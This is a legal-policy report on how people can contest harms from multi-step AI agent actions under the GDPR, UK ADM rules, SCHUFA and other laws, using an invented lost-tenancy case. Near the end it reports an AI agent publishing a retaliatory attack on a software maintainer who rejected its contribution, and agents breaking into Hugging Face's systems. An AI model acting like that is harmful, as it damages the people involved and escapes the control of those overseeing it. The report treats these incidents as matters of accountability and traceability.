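# Contesting the outcome of an AI agent's actions when no single decision was made

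## Appeals against automated decisions and what AI agents change

An automated decision is a conclusion that software reaches about a person without meaningful human involvement, such as refusing them a loan or a welfare benefit. Contesting one means challenging it before someone who has the power to change it. UK and EU law gives people rights to do this, and those rights best fit systems that take in facts about one person and return one answer.

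An AI agent, by contrast, is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with software tools, such as searching a database, sending a message or making a payment, with little or no approval of each step. Someone can end up much worse off after dozens of these actions, even though none of them looks like a refusal. Their grievance may be as strong as the loan applicant's, but they may struggle to say what they are appealing against.

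### An ordinary appeal

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates data protection in the UK. Its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the rejection of an online loan application by a lender's software as an example of a significant decision, meaning one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. (ADM stands for automated decision-making, and the UK GDPR is the country's main data protection law.) The current rules on ADM took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes them as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime that relies on safeguards.

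The lender has to provide four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance for the applicant to put their side, human intervention if they ask for it, and a way to contest the result. In practice, people tend to use the last three together.

The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) describes how this should work. When the lender tells the applicant that it has refused the loan, it must explain that specific refusal rather than repeat its privacy notice. The applicant might need to know what data the software processed, what period the data covered, what the software concluded and which risk factors it found. They can then submit anything the lender missed. A trained reviewer with authority to change the result considers the original data and the new evidence together. The lender has a month from the request to act, and can take two more if the case is complex.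 If the file contained someone else's debt, the reviewer can remove it and the applicant gets a new decision.

Borrowers in the EU have something similar under a new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026 according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). A European Parliament summary states that consumers should be able to get a human to intervene whenever the lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, this includes a clear explanation, a chance to express a view, and a review of both the assessment and the loan decision.

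In this kind of appeal, the applicant claims that they would have repaid the loan, so the lender got the facts wrong and should change the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes this from "recourse", where the applicant accepts the refusal and asks what they would have to change about themselves to qualify next time. An appeal may fail, but *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes its purpose as "a credible second look", which makes authority answerable without guaranteeing that anyone will agree with the result.

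All this rests on assumptions that a loan refusal satisfies so easily that there is rarely any need to state them:

- There is one decision, and the applicant can point to it.
- One organisation took it, and can take it again.
- It happened on a known date, so a reviewer can find the data the software had at the time.
- The organisation can give its reasons.
- The applicant knows that it happened.

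The ICO's advice that lenders use systems able to show the "key decision points" assumes that such points exist. Academic definitions make a similar assumption. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as providing information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. It counts a review, a correction or a rerun as revocation, but still requires a past decision to revoke.

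Knowing whom to blame matters in practice too. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 real challenges to AI, from direct complaints to lawsuits and public protests. The outcomes depended partly on whether the harm was tangible and whether the challengers could attribute it to somebody. The study probably understates the effect of attribution, because the researchers only included cases in which identifiable people made demands of identifiable actors, which excluded anyone who never worked out who had harmed them.

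### How an agent acts

Most current agents are built around a language model. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the other parts. A person gives the agent a goal, and the model plans a series of steps, following written instructions about its role and limits. To carry out a step, it calls a tool, which is software that lets it read or change something outside itself. When the result comes back, the model picks the next step. Many agents also have a memory, where they store information for later use. An agent can also call another agent as if it were a tool, including one run by a different company. An agent's trajectory is the ordered sequence of steps on a task, from instruction to end, and the action log is the stored record of what the agent did.

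An AI agent's planning makes it hard to identify a single decision. A credit model takes an input and produces an output, and that output is the decision. An agent with a broad goal splits it into sub-tasks, delegates some of them, reviews the results and may try again, and the outcome is the combined product of all these steps. Solozobov (2026) calls this "decision diffusion" in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*.

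Solozobov rated four kinds of system on six kinds of evidence that an investigator would want when reconstructing a decision. Software that follows fixed rules supplies five of the six by design, systems that mix rules with machine learning supply three, a machine-learning model with a human reviewer supplies one, and agents supply none. The scores are his own judgement, and he tested no running system. The score for agents is best read as a worst case, because it describes an elaborate set-up in which one agent directs others. Solozobov says that a simple agent with tightly limited tools may have only some of the problems, and he thinks extra record-keeping could recover part of the evidence even in the elaborate set-up.

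When an agent uses tools, it is harder to date the decision being contested. A loan refusal takes effect when the lender issues it, but each tool call, such as sending a message, changing a record or cancelling an appointment, takes effect separately as soon as it runs. Most of the causes of an outcome may be days old by the time the outcome is recognisable. The possible harm depends on what the agent has permission to do. An agent that can only read a database, for example, cannot damage it. IMDA also distinguishes agents that need a person's approval at critical steps from agents that a person only observes or audits afterwards.

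An agent's memory can also make the reasons for a decision hard to trace. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its report on agentic AI, the ICO relays a warning from the people it consulted that one inaccurate item in an agent's memory is likely to affect many later decisions. The explanation for a late step may then be a short note from a much earlier one, with no record of where the note came from. Solozobov adds that logs record effects, such as a sent message or a changed record, but not the grounds for the agent's authority to act. Those grounds were in prompts and working context that the system discarded when the task ended.

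*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a single actor rarely builds or operates an entire agentic system, and that the more the system delegates and revises, the harder it becomes to identify who controlled the relevant decision. The agent at the top of a chain nominally has authority over the task but can see little of how the agents below it reach their results, and those agents work without the wider context. When the chain spans two companies, each may be unable to inspect the other's system.

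Applicants may also not know that there is anything to contest. A lender can write to an applicant when it refuses a loan, but an operator whose agent has refused nothing has no obvious moment to do so. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when people don't know that an organisation is using their information and so cannot exercise their rights. Agents that pass information to each other out of human sight could make this more common.

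It is fair to object that this has always happened in offices staffed by people. Clerks copy down the wrong number, letters get lost, and people are turned down without anyone in particular deciding to refuse them. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Solozobov replies that human organisations have a chain of command, which settles who answers for the result even when nobody can tell who made the mistake, and that groups of agents lack one. This seems right for agents that belong to different companies. It is less convincing inside a single company, where managers still oversee the software, and the ICO states plainly that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal information. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* similarly argues that many of the duties already exist in fragments, and that the hard part is getting them to work across a supply chain.

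### Who is involved

The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent product. The operator is the organisation that runs an agent for its own purposes. The EU AI Act calls the operator the deployer, and data protection law usually treats it as the controller, the party responsible for how personal data is used. The user is the person who gives the agent its task. An affected person is anyone who bears the effects of the agent's actions, whether or not they gave it a task.

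Sometimes the affected person is also the user, as when someone's shopping agent buys the wrong ticket. That person at least knows that an agent acted and which company's product to complain about. They may also have watched the agent or approved some of its steps.

An agent's actions can affect people who never used it and have no way to contest them. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The operator can have a complete technical record of the cancellation while the passenger has no notice, no reference for the action and no way to get it corrected. In 63 public documents about agents, they found only one that clearly described how to challenge an action. Extra approval prompts do little for the passenger because they go to the agent's user.

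A refused borrower never used the lender's software either, of course. But the borrower gets a letter.

### An invented case: the lost tenancy

Some letting agencies already hand much of their work to AI agents. *'Autonomy is earned'* (Constantin, 2026) describes Dwelly, a company that buys UK letting agencies and runs them on its own software. Dwelly estimates that its AI agents complete about 55% of the steps in letting a home with no person involved. They tell applicants the outcome, ask the chosen applicant for a holding deposit and send a reminder if it has not arrived within 12 hours. Under an earlier fixed rule, the process moved on after 48 hours without payment. The AI now considers whether the applicant is still interested, since they may only be travelling, and a person confirms any step with real consequences, such as moving on from an applicant.

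Dwelly's use of AI looks unusual. In a survey of 250 UK estate and letting agents, 85% limited AI to four tasks or fewer, and two-thirds used it to write property descriptions (Loc, 2026, *Estate agents use AI for listings but neglect sales tools*). Still, the ICO also chose a lettings company to illustrate how AI agents could make errors hard to trace and correct. In its example, the company's AI agent judges a potential tenant on incorrect information.

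The case that follows is invented. A tenant applies for a flat. The letting agency's agent takes 40 logged steps over three days, some of them through agents that belong to other companies. Most of the steps are routine. These five matter:

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A data supplier's agent | Attaches another person's debt record to the tenant's file |
| 14 | The letting agency's agent | Writes "payment risk" to shared memory |
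| 23 | A scheduling vendor's sub-agent | Gives the tenant the last viewing slot |
| 31 | The letting agency's agent | Sends a request for documents to an old address |
| 40 | The letting agency's agent | Closes the file under a fixed rule, because no documents came |

The tenant loses the flat, a £300 deposit and £1,200 in temporary housing, which makes £1,500 in all. No step refuses them.

The letting agency is the operator, and whoever there gave the agent its task is the user. The data supplier and the scheduling vendor also have agents in the chain. The tenant is an affected person, and so is the stranger whose debt record is now in someone else's file and who has no reason to suspect it.

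In an example from the ICO's draft guidance, a lettings platform's software analyses a person's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour, then allows or prevents the lease. That person can ask a human to review the answer. The tenant in the invented case would have to choose which step to contest. At step 40, the obvious choice, the agent only applied a rule that a human had already set, which the ICO does not regard as the system making its own decision. The stated reason, that no documents came, is also true. Step 31 used an address that had once been right. Somebody had to have the last viewing slot, and the note at step 14 was a fair reading of the file at the time. Only step 6 is a plain mistake, and it came from a company the tenant may never have heard of.

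A human sign-off before the file closed, of the kind Dwelly describes, might have saved the tenancy, but much would depend on what the reviewer looked at. Someone who opened the file at step 40 would have found a debt record, a note about payment risk and no documents, and could reasonably have clicked to confirm.

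## Is there a decision the law lets a person challenge?

Data protection law gives a person special rights over automated decisions only if there was a decision about that person, no human played a meaningful part in it, and its effect on the person is significant. For the tenant who lost the flat, the effect is plain and the absence of a human is fairly easy to argue, but the decision is hard to find.

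On a fair reading of the current law, the tenant can probably challenge the "payment risk" note at step 14 as a decision, rather than the closure of the file at step 40, where they would look first. The argument relies on an EU judgment about credit scores, and the letting agency could dispute it at several points.

### The tests in EU and UK law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The processing may include profiling, which means using a person's data to evaluate something about them, such as whether they are likely to pay their bills. Organisations can take such decisions only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly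 consented.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR was a ban or only a right that people had to invoke. Davis and Schwemer still called the point unsettled in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (2023). Later that year, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that it was a ban, in the SCHUFA case described below. The difference matters with agents because people who don't know that software assessed them can't invoke a right.

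The UK has replaced its copy of Article 22 with more permissive rules, Articles 22A to 22D. Tighter conditions apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. The ICO describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, 2026). As Erskine-Fox points out, the change is not retroactive, so the old rule still applies to anything an agent decided before 5 February 2026.

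Article 22A keeps the three tests and defines two of them: whether a decision is significant and whether it is solely automated. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Ministers can make regulations about what meets either definition. Neither the UK nor the EU text defines "decision", and ministers have no matching power over that word, so regulators and courts have to interpret it.

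The European Commission also tried to loosen Article 22 in its "Digital Omnibus" proposal of November 2025. It wanted to rewrite the article as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and to establish that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The first change lost support among member states. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the network of digital rights groups EDRi, welcomed a first Council draft that dropped the weakening of Article 22, though EDRi still wanted the whole package rejected.

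The contract clarification then came back in a milder form. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, the second draft, a negotiating text rather than law, keeps the ban and its limited exceptions but puts the clarification in a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides how courts read a law. If the recital survives, a letting agency in the EU could more easily argue that it needs automated decisions to enter into tenancies. The recital wouldn't affect whether the agency had taken a decision at all.

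### Decisions made in several stages

Researchers noticed the problem of locating a decision before AI agents were common. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, looked at processes that have several stages, some manual and some automated, and identified five complications for Article 22. In lettings, they might look like this:

1. **Some people get human review and others don't.** Staff read most applications properly, but the software rejects the weakest ones by itself.
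2. **It is unclear where the decision is.** The software produces a score, then a ranking, then a shortlist, then an email, and any of these could be the decision.
3. **The effect may be potential or actual.** A low ranking costs one applicant a home and costs another nothing, because they have already found somewhere else.
4. **Early automation can rule out later outcomes.** A landlord who chooses carefully between three names still can't choose the fourth applicant, whom the software left out.
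5. **The final step gets too much attention.** Everyone examines the landlord's choice and nobody examines the ranking that shaped it.

In a 2022 review of the article for Jotwell, Hildebrandt thought the focus on the final decision was perhaps the most significant of these challenges. An algorithm's estimate can inform a human's decision about housing, credit or a job and still fall outside Article 22 because the human makes the final decision. People also tend to follow a computer's suggestions, so the human may add little to the decision.

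Binns and Veale used stylised examples, and they doubted that courts or regulators could find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic cases. They were writing about profiling systems rather than agents, but an agent's 40-step trajectory can easily have all five complications at once.

The Court of Justice considered this question in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA is a German credit information agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase anything incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information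 and its customers made the decisions.

The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The judges also worried that counting only the lender's refusal would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

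This is very helpful to the tenant because an early automated evaluation can be a decision even when another organisation acts on it later. It addresses much of Binns and Veale's concern about upstream stages, but leaves open what to do when human review covers only some people.

An agent's memory still differs a good deal from a credit score. SCHUFA gave a lender a number with a fixed meaning for a known purpose. The letting agency's agent wrote a two-word note, "payment risk", which other agents could read, ignore or interpret in different ways. The German court could also rely on a pattern across many loans. To find a similar pattern for the tenant, somebody would have to compare how often applicants with that note and similar applicants without it got a flat.

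The Court's formula describes a score sent to a third party, whereas the letting agency's own agent both wrote the note and closed the file. That difference probably shouldn't help the agency, because it would be odd if a company could avoid the rule by doing both parts itself. UK courts can take the judgment into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU.

### How regulators read "decision"

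The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 defines a decision broadly, as "a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis", which may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. On that wording, a decision doesn't have to come last or be a refusal.

The draft guidance excludes software that only applies a rule a human has already set. The ICO's example is a shop that decides in advance which payment cards it accepts. When the till rejects a card, the person who chose the rule made the decision, not the till. The lettings platform in the ICO's other example does make a decision, because it evaluates the applicant.

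The exclusion is sensible for payment cards, but it fits poorly with another part of the same guidance, where the ICO says that designing or building an automated system does not count as meaningful human involvement. The design happens too early to influence the outcome for any particular person. So if the software only applied a rule that a manager wrote two years ago, the manager made the decision, but if the software evaluated anyone, the manager had no meaningful involvement. An agent can both apply a rule and evaluate someone within a few minutes.

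EU regulators have taken a different view. Their joint guidelines from 2018 give speeding fines based purely on speed-camera evidence as an example of automated decision-making without profiling, even though a speed limit is a clear rule set by humans.

The UK guidance still appears to be a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the previous version will stay available until the new one is final. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the regulator's products on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

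The ICO is also still working out how the rules fit agents. It opened a call for evidence on 8 October and will use the answers to inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). A statutory code carries more weight than ordinary guidance because the ICO takes it into account in enforcement. One of the 30 things the ICO asked for was evidence on how logging supports compliant "multi-stage decisions" (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). The phrase suggests the ICO accepts that a decision can have several stages, but it doesn't settle whether those stages are one decision or many.

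Spain's regulator, the AEPD, has dealt more directly with actions that are not decisions. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) separates Article 22 decisions from "other automated actions". An agent that finds news online and sends employees summaries that match their interests is not taking Article 22 decisions about them. An agent that sends an email is generally not taking one either, but the email might still expose someone's personal data.

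For these other actions, the AEPD wants organisations to manage the risks and design some actions to be reversible. This might have prevented some of the harm in the tenant's case. But these are duties on the operator to plan ahead, and they give the affected person no equivalent of Article 22's right to have someone review the outcome.

The distinction is also less stable than it looks. The AEPD lists unlawful automated decisions among the possible results of an organisation losing control of an agent's reasoning. An agent set up only to send messages and arrange viewings could begin to assess people, and its operator might not notice that it had started taking decisions.

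### Testing the steps in the lost tenancy

The table applies the ICO's draft definition to the five steps that mattered, on the assumption that nobody at the letting agency reviewed any of them.

| Step | Did software reach a conclusion about the tenant? | Effect by itself | Is it a significant decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6: attaches a stranger's debt record | Arguably, that the debt was theirs | None until someone uses the record | Probably not by itself |
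| 14: writes "payment risk" | Yes, about whether they would pay | None directly | Yes, if later steps relied heavily on it |
| 23: gives the last viewing slot | Only if it ranked the applicants | Usually small | Probably not |
| 31: writes to an old address | No | The tenant never sees the request | No |
| 40: closes the file | No, it applied a fixed rule | Loss of the flat | Not on the ICO's draft reading |

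The tenant loses the flat at step 40, and the ICO includes access to housing among the things that can make an effect significant. But the agent didn't evaluate anyone at that step. It only checked whether documents had arrived and followed a rule. The agent did evaluate the tenant at step 14, but it only wrote a note in a file, which didn't by itself take away the tenant's housing.

Step 40 differs from the payment card example, though the letting agency would say the two are alike, because the agent caused the documents to be missing. A shop has no part in which card a shopper carries. Here, the agent sent the request to the wrong address and then treated the tenant's silence as a failure to respond. The person who wrote the rule presumably assumed that applicants would receive the request, so it is hard to see how that person decided that this tenant should lose the flat.

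Even so, this objection shows only that the human-set rule poorly describes what happened. Step 40 still isn't a judgement about the tenant, because sending a request to an old address is not an evaluation. Under the EU guidelines on speed cameras, the tenant would have a better chance of challenging step 40 directly.

The note at step 14 is the best candidate because of SCHUFA. If the note affected how later agents treated the application, the tenant can argue that the agency drew strongly on an automated evaluation. For example, the scheduling sub-agent may have put the tenant last because of the note, or the letting agency's agent may have sent reminders to everyone except applicants marked as risks. If neither happened, and the file would have closed anyway, the note was unfair but may have had no effect.

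At step 6 the data supplier's agent wrongly concluded that another person's debt belonged to the tenant. If it only matched a name and date of birth, it may have applied a rule. If it weighed several uncertain clues, it did something closer to analysis. Under SCHUFA, a supplier can be the one taking the decision, but that case concerned a prediction about a person, whereas a debt record states a fact. The tenant would do better to demand a correction, which is possible even if no decision was made.

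The viewing slot shows why significance is difficult to judge one step at a time. Most people can manage with the last slot, but someone whose file closes soon afterwards may lose their chance of getting the property. The ICO recognises that similar decisions can affect people differently, and advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident they can identify who will be significantly affected. A letting agency could do this for viewing slots, but doing it for every minor choice its AI agents made would mean sending applicants a lot of letters.

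Step 31 is what the AEPD calls an "other automated action". The regulator's concern about confidentiality fits it rather well, because whoever now lives at the old address may have opened a letter about the tenant's application.

All this would change if a human had been involved. The ICO says that the human must have the authority and training to alter the result, and must consider the relevant data before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks are still solely automated. The ICO also expects a record of what the human did. In its example of enough human involvement, a clocking-in system records that an employee is repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

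An employee who clicked "confirm" at step 40 without looking would not meet this standard. The landlord's role might be a bigger problem for the tenant. If the landlord chose carefully from the remaining applicants, the letting agency could say that a human decided who got the flat. The tenant would answer that the landlord never saw their application, which is the fourth of Binns and Veale's complications.

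### Two court cases about government decisions

Courts that review government action have had to identify decisions for much longer. Their rules don't bind a private letting agency, but they show what can happen when a court takes a narrow view of what counts as a decision.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer owed tax and a large amount of interest. A tax official entered information into a template, and a computer generated a letter saying that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including estimated interest. Pintarich took this to mean that the office had waived the rest of the interest, and paid. The office later said that it had never decided to waive anything.

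Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. In their view, a decision needed both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expressed it. The letter was an outward act, but the official had not reached a conclusion about waiving the interest, so there was no decision.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the law's idea of a decision had to keep up with automated systems, which increasingly produced outcomes without a human mental process. The official had caused the letter to go out, and a reasonable person would have read it as a decision. If the tax office could disown it afterwards, it would be difficult for anyone to rely on what the government told them.

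The dissent seems the better guide for cases involving AI agents. If a decision requires a human mind, then the more an organisation automates, the fewer decisions it takes and the less there is for anyone to challenge. Article 22, by contrast, protects people because no human was meaningfully involved. The majority's approach has some merit, since a government shouldn't lose a large sum every time a template contains a badly worded sentence. But a court could deal with that by deciding when the government may correct a mistaken decision, without saying that there was no decision.

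Legislators can also solve this problem directly. Australia's Migration Act treats decisions made by approved computer programs as decisions of the minister. This rule establishes whose decision it is, but still depends on the computer producing something recognisable as a decision.

In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), an environmental group challenged what it called the US government's "land withdrawal review program", which covered about 1,250 separate orders changing the status of public land. Some of these changes could open land to mining. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the program was a name for the continuing work of the Bureau of Land Management, and not an "agency action" that the group could challenge. The group had to challenge a particular action that harmed it, even if going case by case was frustrating.

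The environmental group's case isn't very close to the tenant's, though a company could similarly argue that its agent's trajectory is only a name for many separate operations and that the tenant must say which one harmed them. The group wanted the Court to supervise a policy that affected a great deal of land, while the tenant wants someone to look again at one application for one flat, and all 40 steps were part of handling it. The group also had at least 1,250 actual orders to choose from.

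### Whether the whole chain is one decision

A court that wanted to help the tenant could interpret "decision" more broadly. It could treat a single evaluation, such as the note at step 14, as a decision, or it could treat the whole chain as one decision that resulted in the loss of the flat.

Davis and Schwemer argue for counting individual steps as decisions. They note that under one of the GDPR's recitals, a decision "may include a measure", which suggests lawmakers didn't have only formal rulings in mind. They also argue that letting a company avoid Article 22 by adding a human who makes no practical difference would defeat the article's purpose. Their paper came out before the SCHUFA judgment, which moved considerably toward their position.

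They also raise the obvious objection to treating every automated recommendation as a decision. Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, and on that reading "solely" would exclude very little, because almost any process that ends with a human contains an automated recommendation somewhere earlier. They quote the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who describes a decision as taking a stance towards a person and separates it from the stages that prepare or support it, which include much of what an agent does.

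Treating the chain as one decision matches the tenant's experience of applying for a flat and not getting it. It also means a company would gain nothing by dividing a task into small steps. Agents divide tasks this way anyway, so a company could otherwise escape Article 22 without trying to. And the tenant wouldn't have to identify step 14 before seeing any records, which would be unreasonable because they need the records to discover that the step exists.

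Ana Beduschi, a professor at the University of Exeter, describes the legal problem in similar terms but proposes a different answer. In the university's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*, she says the challenge with agents is to understand and oversee "an evolving process" as well as to explain a single output. She thinks the GDPR remains a sound baseline and wants to add audits, impact assessments and continuing oversight, with the ability to stop an agent. These measures would probably prevent more errors than a broader definition of "decision" would, but they would do less for a tenant who has already lost a flat and wants someone to reconsider.

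The whole-chain approach can also leave people with less protection. Suppose an employee had properly reviewed the viewing schedule at step 23. If all 40 steps count as one decision, the letting agency can say that a human was meaningfully involved in it, and the tenant loses their rights over every step. If step 14 is a separate decision, it remains solely automated whatever happened at step 23. A court could avoid this by asking whether the human reviewed the part that mattered, but then it would have to examine the individual steps after all.

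Another problem is that three companies ran parts of the chain. In SCHUFA, OQ could pursue the company that calculated her score. If the law treats the outcome here as a single decision by the letting agency, the tenant might be able to question only the agency, which may know very little about how the data supplier matched the debt. Who is responsible for what is a separate question, but the definition of a decision shouldn't make it harder to answer.

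In other cases, the agent never assesses the person. A second tenant might have a perfect file, with no debt record or note about risk, but the agent sends the request for documents to an old address and the file closes. Calling this an automated decision about the tenant stretches the word "decision" a long way, since the problem is really a lost letter. But the second tenant has lost just as much as the first, and it would be uncomfortable to tell them they have fewer rights because the software never rated them badly.

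The most workable rule is probably a compromise that counts a chain as one decision if it ends in a significant effect on someone and at least one automated step evaluated that person in a way that later steps relied on. Human involvement should take the case outside the rules only if it extended to that evaluation. The operator holds the logs, so it should have to show that the evaluation made no difference. The first tenant would then have a decision to challenge unless the letting agency could show that the note played no part. The second would have to rely on claims that don't require a decision, such as a complaint about inaccurate data.

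This goes further than SCHUFA, and an EU court might hesitate to adopt it. In the EU, anything that counts as a decision falls under the ban unless one of the three exceptions applies, so a broad definition could make a lot of ordinary agent use unlawful. There is less reason to hesitate in the UK, where most automated decisions are now lawful and the organisation mainly has to provide safeguards. The ICO could put a rule like this in its final guidance without banning anything.

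### Other laws that give a right to an explanation or an appeal

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person a separate right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the decision, as long as they based it on the system's output. This avoids most of the arguments about the word "solely".

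Article 86 is narrower in other ways. It gives a right to an explanation but not to a review, and it still requires a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also applies only to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and not to all of those. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not private lettings. A tenant in Dublin would therefore have to argue that the "payment risk" note was a credit assessment, and the agency would reply that it was only checking whether to let a flat.

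Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the rules for the listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027, and they intended to adopt the change formally before August, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so its own date may not have moved. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the chapter that the reform delays. The safest assumption is that people will not be able to rely on Article 86 until December 2027.

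California's privacy regulator has written rules for "automated decisionmaking technology", and businesses that already use it for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Significant decisions include those that result in someone being given or denied housing. Businesses covered by the state's privacy law must give people notice before they use the technology, explain how they used it if asked, and generally let people opt out. For many decisions, a business can refuse opt-outs if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

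California's definition depends on whether the technology replaced a human, and it has no express exception for software that follows a human's rule. This might help the tenant at step 40, because an employee would otherwise have closed the file. The letting agency could still say that it never denied anyone housing and only closed an incomplete application. A regulator would need to look at how closing the file affected the applicant rather than what the agency called it.

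Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, used the broadest test of these laws. It covered AI systems that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision", including one about housing. A factor was substantial if an AI system generated it, it assisted in making the decision and it could change the outcome. The "payment risk" note would have a good chance of meeting that test. The tenant wouldn't have to prove that the agency drew strongly on the note, only that the note assisted in making the decision and could have changed the outcome.

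The 2024 Act required the deployer, after an adverse decision, to give the person the main reasons for it, let them correct inaccurate data and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Legislators under pressure to rewrite the Act postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and the 2024 wording may no longer be the law.

Even this broad test depends on the deployer recognising that it has made an adverse decision, and a letting agency that has only closed an incomplete file may not realise it has made one.

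## Finding out that an agent acted and who runs it

To challenge what an AI agent did, people have to know that an agent was involved and whom to write to. The tenant knows which letting agency they applied to, but not that software closed their file or that two other companies' agents took part. Other people can't name any company.

Existing law helps only a little. The EU AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people who deal directly with one know that it is AI. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that those people may still not know which system it is. The requirement also doesn't help someone whose booking an agent cancels in a database, because that person never deals with the agent directly.

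### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. The agent responded by publishing a 1,100-word attack on him on its blog. Willison (2026) quotes the comment in which the agent linked to the attack and accused Shambaugh of "prejudice".

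Shambaugh could tell that he was dealing with an agent, but not whose it was. In his series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he complained of "zero traceability". He asked the owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, and to prove the agent was theirs by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. He also analysed the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and found that it had worked at regular intervals for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it didn't identify who had set it running.

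The operator came forward after six days, still anonymously. They had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. They said they had barely supervised it and hadn't read the attack before it went out. Shambaugh couldn't verify any of this. He put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without direction, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that there was no agent and a human had written it. The difference matters for assigning blame, but Shambaugh needed to identify the same person in each case.

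He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account became inactive. But he couldn't easily have sued the operator or reported them to a regulator, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the agent's deployer as unknown.

The same week, the technology news site Ars Technica covered the story and printed quotes attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. AI had produced false material about him in both cases, but this time he knew whom to complain to, and the publisher had a reputation to protect. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised.

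Companies with security teams can have the same problem. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. According to Tech Policy Press's *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Hugging Face didn't yet know that the agents belonged to OpenAI, which said five days later that it was responsible.

### What an identifier can identify

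An agent identifier is a mark that shows that an agent is acting, which agent it is and who is responsible for it. Chan and colleagues compare it to the tail number on an aircraft. Someone who wants to complain about a low-flying plane needs the tail number, and knowing that the plane was a Boeing 747 doesn't help much. Agent identifiers can likewise specify a type of agent or an individual agent.

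| What the identifier picks out | Example from the lost tenancy | Use in a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The language model behind the letting agency's agent | Very little, since many unrelated organisations may use it |
| A product | The lettings software that the agency uses | Shows which developer to contact about a defect |
| A running instance | The agent's three days of work on this application | Lets the operator find the right records |
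| A sub-agent | The scheduling vendor's agent that gave out the last viewing slot | Shows that another company took part |
| A responsible person or organisation | The letting agency | Tells the tenant where to send the complaint |

To complain about an agent's action, a person needs to know which organisation is responsible so that they can contact it. They also need to identify the running instance of the agent, because otherwise the organisation may be unable to work out which of its agents' many tasks the complaint is about.

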